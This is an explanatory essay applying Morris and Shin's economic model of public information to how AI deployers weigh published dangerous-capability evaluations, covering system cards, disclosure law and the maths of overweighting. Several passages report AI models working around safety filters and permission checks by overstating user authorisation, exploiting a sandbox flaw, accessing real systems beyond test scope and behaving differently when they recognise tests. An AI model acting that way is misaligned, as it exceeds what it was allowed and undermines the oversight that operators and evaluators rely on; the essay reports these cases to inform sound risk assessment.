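# Publishing dangerous-capability evaluations to AI deployers: Morris and Shin's theory of the social value of public information

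## What is published about a model's dangerous capabilities, and what must deployers decide?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. Before the developer releases it, staff and outside specialists run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or can cause such harm by acting on its own. Developers publish some of the results. Many readers are deployers, organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or operations, and they have to decide how much to let the model do.

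In 2002 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published an economic model of people who want to make the right choice and also want to choose as others do. Each person has an announcement that everybody hears and whatever they have found out alone. Morris and Shin had central banks and financial markets in mind, but deployers reading a developer's test results are in a similar position. How similar depends on what a deployer is choosing, what developers publish, what the law requires them to disclose and to whom, and what a deployer can discover with its own tests.

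### One firm's decision

An imaginary firm sells payroll software to other businesses and wants a real model, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to work on its code. In the most cautious arrangement, the firm's engineers would type questions into a chat window and copy back the answers they like. The firm could go further and let the model read the whole codebase and propose changes for a person to approve, or run commands in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from everything else. In the least cautious arrangement, the model would work overnight, unattended, with passwords to the live system that holds customers' salaries and bank details. Each step saves labour but exposes more to the model's mistakes and to any outsider who hijacks it by planting instructions in a file it reads.

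One point on that line is the level of use that would be right for the firm if it knew how dangerous the model is. Economists call such an unknown the state and write it θ. The firm never observes θ, so it has to choose using evidence about it. Cyber results matter directly, since a model that is good at breaking into software could do so inside the firm's own network. Biology results matter mostly through the firm's customers, because if the firm puts the model behind a help window that anyone can use, a stranger could ask it about pathogens.

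### The documents a deployer can read

The most detailed document is usually the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than two hundred pages long and covers two configurations of a single model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to individuals and organisations it has vetted.

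On biology, Anthropic publishes test scores, expert ratings and an overall judgment. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic concludes that the model may be able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model does not reach CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the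 rare experts a team needs to make a new weapon.

Anthropic is blunter about the model's cyber capabilities, which it calls the strongest of any model it has released. It adds that its filters will keep blocking some harmless requests as a margin of safety. For the payroll firm, though, the most useful findings may be about how the model behaves at work. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have read, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident.

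The published results leave out a good deal. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and it ran several of the biology tests on an earlier version without safeguards. That is the right way to measure raw ability, but the firm would buy a different version. The rule that turns scores into a verdict is also hard to find. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the successor model's card and agreed with Anthropic that the model does not reach CB-2, but complained that outsiders can't tell what higher score would have changed the verdict. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. System cards also can't cover the firm's own codebase, permissions and staff.

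System cards also go out of date quickly. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had cut its biology blocks by about 85% by August. A deployer relying on the launch document would have been wrong about the safeguards within two months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report at intervals, which covers all its models together and gives an argument that its safeguards keep the overall risk at the stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models, which a deployer could not learn about from any system card. The report describes the situation as of July 15, a month before publication. A risk report can also correct the record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's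 reading of the report, highlights Anthropic's admission that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also notes that the rating for misalignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions) rose from "very low" to "low".

The public reads a redacted version. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic justified redacting text on the grounds that it would help people misuse the model, or that it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. Anthropic's technical staff could see the full text, and the company promised the same access to some outside reviewers.

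Those reviewers produce another kind of document, a review of the developer's own report. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. METR saw material that the public had not, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such a review gives a deployer a valuable second opinion, but the deployer has to take part of the evidence behind it on trust. Government institutes test models too, and their findings often reach deployers inside the developer's own document. For example, the card for Fable 5.2 has a section on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks every evaluator to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version of the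 model, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. It also asks evaluators to withhold details that would help an attacker.

None of these includes raw incident records. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and complained in September that the company had not released them. A deployer with less influence, such as a payroll firm, is unlikely to get them either.

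### Who has a right to be told

Much of this publishing was voluntary until recently, and some of it still is. The laws differ most in who has a right to the information.

California requires the most public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, stating the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Because the law requires only summaries, the tables of scores in Anthropic's card probably go beyond it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul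 signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its amended form closely follows California's law.

The European Union requires developers to publish less. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they have no general duty to publish safety test results. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act, also promise to publish a summarised report on a model where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

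Unlike California, Europe gives some deployers their own right to information from the developer. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges the developer to give "downstream providers", the companies that build its model into their own AI systems, documentation that provides a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Under the Code, they can ask for more, and signatories should normally answer within 14 days. The payroll firm would qualify if it built the model into its product, but a company that only uses someone else's finished assistant would not. The documentation must at least cover items such as licence terms, architecture, input formats and training data, but the Act puts evaluation results on a separate list of information for regulators.

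Developers disclose more to regulators than to the public. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation, including test results, and signatories of the Code send it a full safety and security report on each model that carries systemic risk. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Deployers don't ordinarily see any of this information. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues likewise recommend that developers disclose some information about internally used models in public system cards and some in private periodic reports to the authorities.

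At the US federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's headline, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls it "morally binding". The terms described in the press cover what companies do internally and don't include a duty to publish audit results or send them to deployers.

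The administration has also kept secret its framework for testing frontier models before release. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration finished the document by its August 1 deadline, then declined to disclose the contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked the president to release it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material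 protected by other statutes, and privileged internal papers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

A deployer such as the payroll firm can infer very little from a model's release, because it doesn't know what the government would have tested or what result would have worried officials.

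### What the firm can find out for itself

The firm can run a trial in its own system, as Anthropic's early-access customers did with Fable 5. Anthropic printed their feedback in its launch announcement. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Suppose the firm has the model redo 500 old programming jobs, and each attempt takes in 400,000 tokens and puts out 20,000. The input costs $1,600 and the output $400, so the computing comes to about $2,000. Paying engineers to pick the jobs and review the model's work will almost certainly cost more.

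A deployer can also attack its own set-up, which is called red-teaming. Staff hide malicious instructions in a support ticket or a code comment and watch whether the model obeys them. The token bill is of the same order, but the skill is scarcer, which is one reason to hire outside testers who have tried the same tricks elsewhere. Red-teaming works for cyber risks and for misbehaviour by the model, but it hardly works for biology. No payroll firm will repeat an exercise like one of Anthropic's, in which five PhD biologists worked for 16 hours, each with a specialist in using language models, and independent experts then graded the results.

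Once the model is in use, the firm has its incident logs, which are inexpensive to keep but slow to reveal rare events. If the model gets around a permission check in one completion out of ten thousand, the upper end of what Anthropic saw internally, a firm that runs 5,000 completions a month should expect one case every two months, and will learn of it only if someone is looking for it.

### Signals, and what other firms do

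In the economists' terms, a system card is a public signal, meaning information that every deployer sees and knows the others see. The payroll firm reads that the model sometimes works around permission checks, and it knows that its competitors, insurer and larger customers have read the same line. This meaning of "public" is narrower than the legal one. A confidential document sent to every deployer would be a public signal among them if each knew the rest had it, even though it could not be published. A report that goes only to the AI Office is not a signal to deployers.

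The result of the firm's own trial is a private signal, because its competitors don't see it. For example, the firm might learn that the model deleted a test database.

Signals differ in precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so its score on a fresh set of similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere in that range. With 400 questions, the interval would be about half as wide and the precision four times as high. The payroll firm gets the same improvement by trying the model on 400 old jobs instead of 100. This arithmetic covers only the random error from the choice of questions, not how well a test score tracks real danger, which is harder to establish.

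The firm's best choice may also depend on what other firms do. Choices are strategic complements if an action becomes more attractive to one firm as others do more of it. Suppose most payroll vendors let a model change their code with one human approval. Auditors and corporate customers get used to the arrangement and stop asking about it, which makes it easier for the firm to work that way too. Choices are strategic substitutes if an action becomes less attractive to one firm as others do more of it. Fable 5.1 will look for security holes in source code for any customer, and payroll vendors tend to build on the same open-source libraries. If a dozen competitors have already used the model to search those libraries and reported the holes they found, the firm has fewer left to find and less reason to give the model the time and access to look.

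## How can free and unbiased public information make decisions worse?

A firm that decides alone can't lose by receiving free information. The payroll firm, for example, can ignore a useless system card and give a useful one the weight its accuracy deserves. Morris and Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this reasoning can fail for a group whose members also want to match one another. The public signal in their game is free and unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Everyone knows how accurate the signal is and responds to it sensibly. Yet the group can end up further from the right decision than if it had heard no announcement.

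Morris and Shin's examples come from official statistics. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures in the belief that noise in the monthly figures made market prices too volatile, and flawed data on British earnings were partly blamed for needlessly tight credit in 1998. The theorems also apply outside finance, to any large group that fits their assumptions, but how well AI deployers fit them is a separate question.

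### What each firm wants

Give every level of use a number, with the chat window at 0 and the unattended overnight agent at 10. (The game itself has no end points, and before any evidence arrives no number is likelier than another.) Firm i picks a level aᵢ. The right level, θ, is the same for every firm, which is a strong assumption when one deployer runs payroll and another runs a hospital. The firm's payoff is

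uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

The first part is a penalty for missing θ. It grows with the square of the distance, so the penalty for missing by 4 is four times the penalty for missing by 2. In the second part, Lᵢ is the average squared distance between firm i's choice and everyone's choices, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across all firms. The coordination weight r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the firm cares about the second part relative to the first.

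Subtracting L̄ turns matching into a contest in which one firm's gain is another's loss. Take three firms at levels 4, 5 and 6. The middle firm's average squared distance from the group, including itself, is 2/3, and for each of the other two it is 5/3. The average of the three is 4/3, so the middle firm is 2/3 ahead and the others are each 1/3 behind. If all three moved to 5, every distance would be zero and no firm would be ahead. Economists call this kind of game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

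Since the gains and losses from matching cancel, they drop out when Morris and Shin average the payoffs to get social welfare (they also divide by 1 − r, which only changes the units):

W = −(average of (aᵢ − θ)² across firms)

In the model, social welfare depends only on how close firms get to the right level of use. This assumption fits deployers if a firm that is out of line with the industry simply loses customers to competitors. If agreement has value in itself, for instance because firms can share security tools, the welfare function needs another term and the conclusion can change.

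### The best reply

The payroll firm is one of very many, so its choice doesn't noticeably move L̄ or the average action, ā. If it raises aᵢ slightly, the penalty for missing θ changes at the rate 2(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ), and the penalty for standing apart from the others changes at the rate 2r(aᵢ − ā). At the best choice the two rates add up to zero in expectation, which gives

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā]

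where Eᵢ means firm i's expectation given everything it knows. Suppose r is 0.75, and the firm thinks that the right level is 6 but expects other firms to average 4. It will choose 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5.

If everybody knew θ, everybody would choose it. That would be best for each firm and for society, so the wish to match does no harm without uncertainty. In the game, each firm has two pieces of evidence. The system card is the public signal, y = θ + η, and the firm's own trial is its private signal, xᵢ = θ + εᵢ. The errors η and εᵢ follow bell curves centred on zero, with precision α for the card and β for the trial. They are also independent of one another, so a mistake in the card tells a firm nothing about the mistake in its trial. (Real tests often share their flaws, which complicates matters.) A firm that cared only about being right would weight the two signals by their precision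 and arrive at the estimate

Eᵢ[θ] = (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β)

If no firm ran a trial, every firm would choose y. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from θ, would then be 1/α, and a better card would always help. The card can therefore do harm only by changing how firms use private evidence.

### Solving for what firms do

To find the equilibrium, Morris and Shin guess the form of the answer and check that it holds together. Suppose every other firm puts some weight κ on its own trial and the rest on the card, so that aⱼ = κxⱼ + (1 − κ)y. With very many firms, the errors in the trials cancel out, and the average action is ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y. The payroll firm knows y but not θ, so it expects ā to be κEᵢ[θ] + (1 − κ)y. Putting that into the best reply gives

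aᵢ = (1 − r + rκ)Eᵢ[θ] + r(1 − κ)y

The firm's trial result enters this expression only through Eᵢ[θ], where its coefficient is β/(α + β). So the weight that the firm puts on its own trial is β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β). In equilibrium the firm follows the same rule as everybody else, and this weight has to equal κ:

κ = β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β)

Solving for κ gives β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)]. The equilibrium action is therefore

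aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ]/[α + β(1 − r)]

Morris and Shin go on to prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

The formula is the one for the firm's best estimate of θ, with β(1 − r) in place of β, so the firm acts as though its own trial were less precise than it is. With r at 0.75, it treats a trial on 400 old programming jobs as if it had used only 100. The card therefore gets more influence than its precision warrants, which is called overweighting. *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* (2020) proves that the same pattern holds in a broad class of such games, including ones where the state changes over time and ones played on networks. In these games, people act like a single forecaster who cares only about the state but discounts the precision of private information by the strength of the matching motive.

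### Guesses about guesses

Why should a firm discount its trial like this when it knows exactly how good the trial is? Suppose the card and the trial are equally precise, but the card indicates a level of 2 and the payroll firm's trial indicates 10. The firm's best estimate of θ is then 6, the midpoint.

Next the firm estimates what other firms believe. It hasn't seen their trials, but since it thinks θ is 6, it expects their trials to average 6. It also knows they have all read the card, which gives θ as 2, so it expects their estimates of θ to average 4. Each of those firms is making the same kind of guess about its rivals, and the payroll firm expects those guesses to average 3. Another round gives 2.5. Each round halves the distance to the card's value, because the card is the only evidence the firm can be sure the others have. More generally, the weight on the firm's own trial is β/(α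 + β) in its estimate of θ, and each further round of guessing multiplies that weight by β/(α + β).

The best reply is a weighted average of all these rounds. A share 1 − r of the firm's choice comes from its own estimate, a share (1 − r)r from its guess about others' estimates, a share (1 − r)r² from its guess about their guesses, and so on. With r at 0.75, those shares are 25%, about 19%, about 14% and so on, and the firm chooses 3.6 even though its best estimate is 6. Morris and Shin trace the whole effect to this drift. If every firm had the same evidence, each would expect the others' estimates to equal its own, so the guesses would all coincide and each firm would choose its best estimate.

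The payroll firm is reasoning correctly. It expects the others to average 2.8, which is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2. Excluding the loss from uncertainty it can't reduce, its expected loss is 1.92 if it chooses 3.6 and 7.68 if it chooses 6, because 6 is so far from the average it expects. An informal agreement to act on honest estimates wouldn't hold. If all the other firms kept to it, the payroll firm would expect them to average 4, and its best reply would be 4.5 rather than 6.

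The firm's managers already know how noisy the card is, so telling them would change nothing. They also know that the other firms will rely on it. The problem therefore differs from the usual complaint that people trust official documents too much.

### When a better card makes things worse

Subtracting θ from the equilibrium action leaves only the errors:

aᵢ − θ = [αη + β(1 − r)εᵢ]/[α + β(1 − r)]

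The card's error has variance 1/α and the trial's has variance 1/β. Since the errors are independent, their contributions to the expected square simply add up, and expected welfare is

−[α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²

Without the minus sign this is the mean squared error, which should be as small as possible.

Better private evidence always lowers it. Differentiating with respect to β gives an expression that is negative for every value of α, β and r in the game's range. A more precise trial is less noisy, and it also draws weight away from a card that was getting too much. But for a more precise card those two effects pull in opposite directions, because the card becomes less noisy and firms lean on it harder. The rate at which the mean squared error changes with α is

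[(2r − 1)(1 − r)β − α]/[α + β(1 − r)]³

The denominator is positive, so a slightly better card raises the error exactly when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This threshold is positive only if r is above one half, so the error can rise only when firms care more about matching one another than about being right.

Suppose β is 1 and r is 0.75. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.25, or one-eighth. The last column shows the error if every firm gave the card only the weight its precision warrants.

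| Precision of the card (α) | Weight firms give it | Weight its precision warrants | Mean squared error | Error with the warranted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no card) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The card does the most damage in the second row, where its error has a variance of 8. At the warranted weight of 1/9, that noise would add about 0.10 to the mean squared error. Firms give the card three times that weight, and because the noise's contribution grows with the square of the weight, it adds nine times as much, or 0.89. The noise in the firms' own trials adds another 0.44, for a total of 1.33. If the trials became twice as precise, the total would fall to 0.64.

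The last column shows that firms would do better with even the poorest card than without it if they used it properly. They do worse because they give too little weight to their own information. A card with a precision of one half leaves them only as well off as they would be without one, so the work of producing it gains society nothing. When the card is as precise as the firms' own information, it is clearly worth having, though they still lose more than a third of the possible reduction in error.

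Since the error first rises and then falls as the card becomes more precise, a publisher who can choose any precision up to some ceiling should either publish at the ceiling or publish nothing. Morris and Shin call this a "bang-bang" solution. Suppose a developer could publish a card with a precision of 0.6, which would lower the error to 0.92. If redactions cut the precision to 0.2, the error would be 1.30, worse than publishing either the full card or nothing. In this game, then, publishing a little is not a safe compromise, though the game leaves out developers' reasons for redacting.

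Morris and Shin find overreaction to public information both when signals are normally distributed and when each signal has only two possible values. The result does depend on firms wanting to act alike. Firms that would rather differ rely too heavily on private evidence instead. For example, payroll vendors would rather differ if they gain little by searching the same open-source libraries for the same security holes.

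### How bad would the card have to be?

Many readers took this as an argument against transparency. *The Economist* ran a 2004 article headlined "It's not always good to talk". Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, kept the game unchanged and argued that it favours publication.

The first objection is that a slightly better public signal can do harm only if the signal is less than one-eighth as precise as what each person knows privately. This is because the threshold, (2r − 1)(1 − r), peaks at one-eighth when r is three-quarters. For any other r, the public signal has to be even less precise. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, for example, its error variance would have to be more than 10⅔ times the private signal's. If the payroll firm has tried Fable 5.1 on 400 old jobs, improving the card could do harm only if the card was worth fewer than 50 such jobs as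 evidence.

Second, Svensson compares publishing a card with publishing nothing. Without a card, firms rely on their trials alone and the mean squared error is 1/β. Publishing a card gives a lower error when α is greater than β(2r − 1). Since r is less than 1, this threshold is always below β, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none. With r at 0.75 and a trial of 400 jobs, the card has to be as precise as a trial of more than 200 jobs.

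Svensson adds that complete silence is impossible, because people always have some public information. If Anthropic had published no card for Fable 5.1, deployers would still have shared the previous model's card, the press coverage, the price, and the fact that Anthropic was willing to sell the model. Suppose this information has a combined precision of 0.05, with β at 1 and r at 0.75 as before. Without the new card, the mean squared error is already 1.25. Raising the total precision of public information above 0.25 would reduce that error, so an independent card with a precision of just over 0.2 would be worth publishing. If deployers had no other public information, the card would need a precision above 0.5. If the background information already has a precision of one-eighth or more, any additional public information reduces the error.

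Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, but observed that the precision a public signal needs to do better than silence can be high when r is close to 1. It is 50% of the private precision at r = 0.75, 80% at r = 0.9 and 90% at r = 0.95. They also thought the comparison with silence was more relevant for someone deciding whether to disclose anything at all. The debate, they said, then becomes whether the public signal is precise enough, which is an empirical question with different answers in different settings. They also called for more work on two complications, signals that share errors and measures of welfare that count agreement.

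Svensson's one-eighth can also mislead if r is very high. At r = 0.95, a better card does harm only while its precision is below 0.045 of the trial's, but the damage in that range can be severe. Substituting the threshold into the error formula gives a worst-case error of 1/[4r(1 − r)] times the error under silence, which is 1.33 times at r = 0.75 and more than five times at r = 0.95. Firms that care about almost nothing except matching will rely heavily on a nearly worthless card. Nobody appears to have estimated r for AI deployers, so it would be rash to assume that it is low enough to be harmless. It may also change over time. Morris and Shin mention a suggestion by the economist Paul Krugman in 2001 that companies' investment decisions were starting to resemble the hair-trigger behaviour of financial investors.

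### Does the evaluator know more than the deployer?

Svensson's objection is strong because central banks spend far more than any private firm on gathering and analysing economic data, so it would be very surprising if their information were eight times as noisy as a private firm's. As evidence, Svensson cited Romer and Romer (2000). *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* found that the US central bank knew considerably more about inflation than commercial forecasters did. Romer and Romer took Federal Reserve and commercial forecasts made at the same time and calculated which weighted combination would have best predicted actual inflation. The best weight was close to one on the Federal Reserve's forecast and close to zero on the commercial forecast.

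Later research has been less favorable to the Federal Reserve. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, compared its staff forecasts from 1984 to 2015 with a monthly survey of private forecasters, letting the size of any advantage vary over time. The Federal Reserve used to know more about near-term growth and inflation, but this advantage disappeared in the later years. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, found that part of the advantage had come from the Federal Reserve having a good idea of what it would do with interest rates, while everyone else had to guess. They attribute between 20% and 30% of the gap in mean squared error to monetary policy. When market expectations about interest rates matched the Federal Reserve's own assumptions, it seemed to have no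 informational advantage.

These findings don't mean that central banks should stay silent. A bank that has lost its lead is still far more than one-eighth as precise as a private forecaster, and the survey in these comparisons averages many forecasters, which tends to make it more accurate than most of them individually. But the research does show that an institution's informational advantage needs to be measured, that it can vanish within a few decades, and that part of it may be knowledge of the institution's own plans. An AI developer also knows its own plans. If it intends to loosen a safeguard in August, it can tell deployers in June, which gives them information that no test score can provide.

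On resources alone, a frontier developer looks at least as well placed as a central bank, and no payroll firm could match its testing. But it is hard to establish how much those resources improve accuracy. Anyone can score inflation forecasts once a statistics office publishes the actual figure, but nobody will ever publish the true danger of Claude Fable 5.1. We would expect a year without a disaster from a harmless model, but also from a dangerous one whose safeguards held or whose users happened not to try anything harmful.

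People who work on these tests acknowledge the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) grants that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it and that good evaluations are hard to build. Both mainly concern how a model behaves. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, at least when the model passes, because a model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test has shown that it can. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a pass is little evidence of when the system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the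 harm could happen in a particular deployment. The payroll firm needs to know those things to choose a level of use.

In the game, α is the precision of the signal that deployers receive, which may be a good deal lower than the precision of what the evaluator knows, because the evaluator can't always publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to extensive internal data. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Deployers who read the published version therefore see METR's main conclusions but only a minority of the best evidence for them.

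Good access does not guarantee agreement either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece, drew on a private version of the August report and other non-public data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Because two well-informed parties can read much the same evidence differently, either reading could be wrong.

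Some outside reviewers get much less access than that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review like this can catch a bad argument, but it adds no new measurements of the model, so a deployer shouldn't count it as a second test.

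Central banks and AI developers share the problem that they learn from the people they inform. Morris and Shin (2005) compare a central bank to someone holding up a mirror to the economy. The more the bank shapes what markets believe, the more it sees only its own reflection, and it could avoid this only if it were omniscient. Anthropic likewise learns about Fable 5.1 partly from customers' reports. If customers all settle on the level of use the card suggests, their reports will contain little about what happens at other levels.

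Svensson's comparison also assumes that both sides are estimating the same thing, the state of the whole economy, but much of what matters to a deployer is specific to its own deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict what models do in the world. It says that understanding the risk in practice requires looking at actual deployments and their users. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A developer could know a model very well in general and still know less than the payroll firm about what the model does with the firm's permissions, on the firm's code.

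So α and β have to be compared separately for each kind of danger. For biological weapons, the payroll firm's own β is close to zero, and almost any competent published test is better than publishing nothing. For the chance that an overnight agent damages the payroll database, the firm's trial may be much better evidence than a published test. If the firm has rerun 500 old jobs and r is 0.75, a published result has to be more informative than 250 of those jobs to be better than publishing nothing, and most of the tasks behind a system card look nothing like payroll software.

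## How much does a published evaluation tell a deployer that its own tests do not?

Nobody has measured α for a system card, because there is no true figure to compare its results with. But evaluators know many of the ways a published result can be inaccurate, and there are numbers for some of them.

The error from the choice of questions is the easiest to measure and probably matters least to the payroll firm. Suppose a model answers 83% of 400 questions correctly. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, which is a variance of 3.5. Suppose also that scores on this test typically differ from the model's performance on the firm's work by another 10 points, because the questions don't look much like payroll work. (The 10 is only an illustration. Developers publish no such figure, and it's hard to see how they could calculate one.) That adds a variance of 100. If the developer quadrupled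 the number of questions, the total variance would fall from 103.5 to 100.9, and α would rise by less than 3%.

Tests of severe behaviour are often much smaller. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the payroll firm better reasons to hesitate over this result. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it did for its cyber tests at the time. The model's task was to break in, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models like Fable 5. The firm's agent will have a different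 job and will run with those safeguards.

### Did the testers see what the model can do?

A pass on a capability test is fairly solid evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure could mean either that it can't or that the testers gave it too few attempts, the wrong tools or poor instructions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power that ordinary users have, and so get much more out of the same models. A developer's best score may therefore overstate what a stranger could get from the model through the payroll firm's help window, and a hurried test by a small team may understate what a well-funded criminal group could do with it.

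Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and may then act differently than in use. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument about misalignment. Models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes. A clean record in tests is therefore weaker evidence than a clean record in use.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The payroll firm will tell its agent that the salaries are real, so it is hard to say how much of this behaviour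 would carry over.

Tests also become less informative once models score close to the maximum, because they can no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, and the company now rates that risk "low" with noticeably less confidence. Evaluators then have to rely on less rigorous evidence. In May, METR judged the survey evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report weak, partly because of the sample size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its own estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A careless reader could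 easily confuse that rate of model improvement with the staff's estimate of their own speedup.

### With safeguards or without

Developers can test a model before or after they add safeguards, and the results can suggest different levels of risk. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with four models that are now long out of date. They first asked chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

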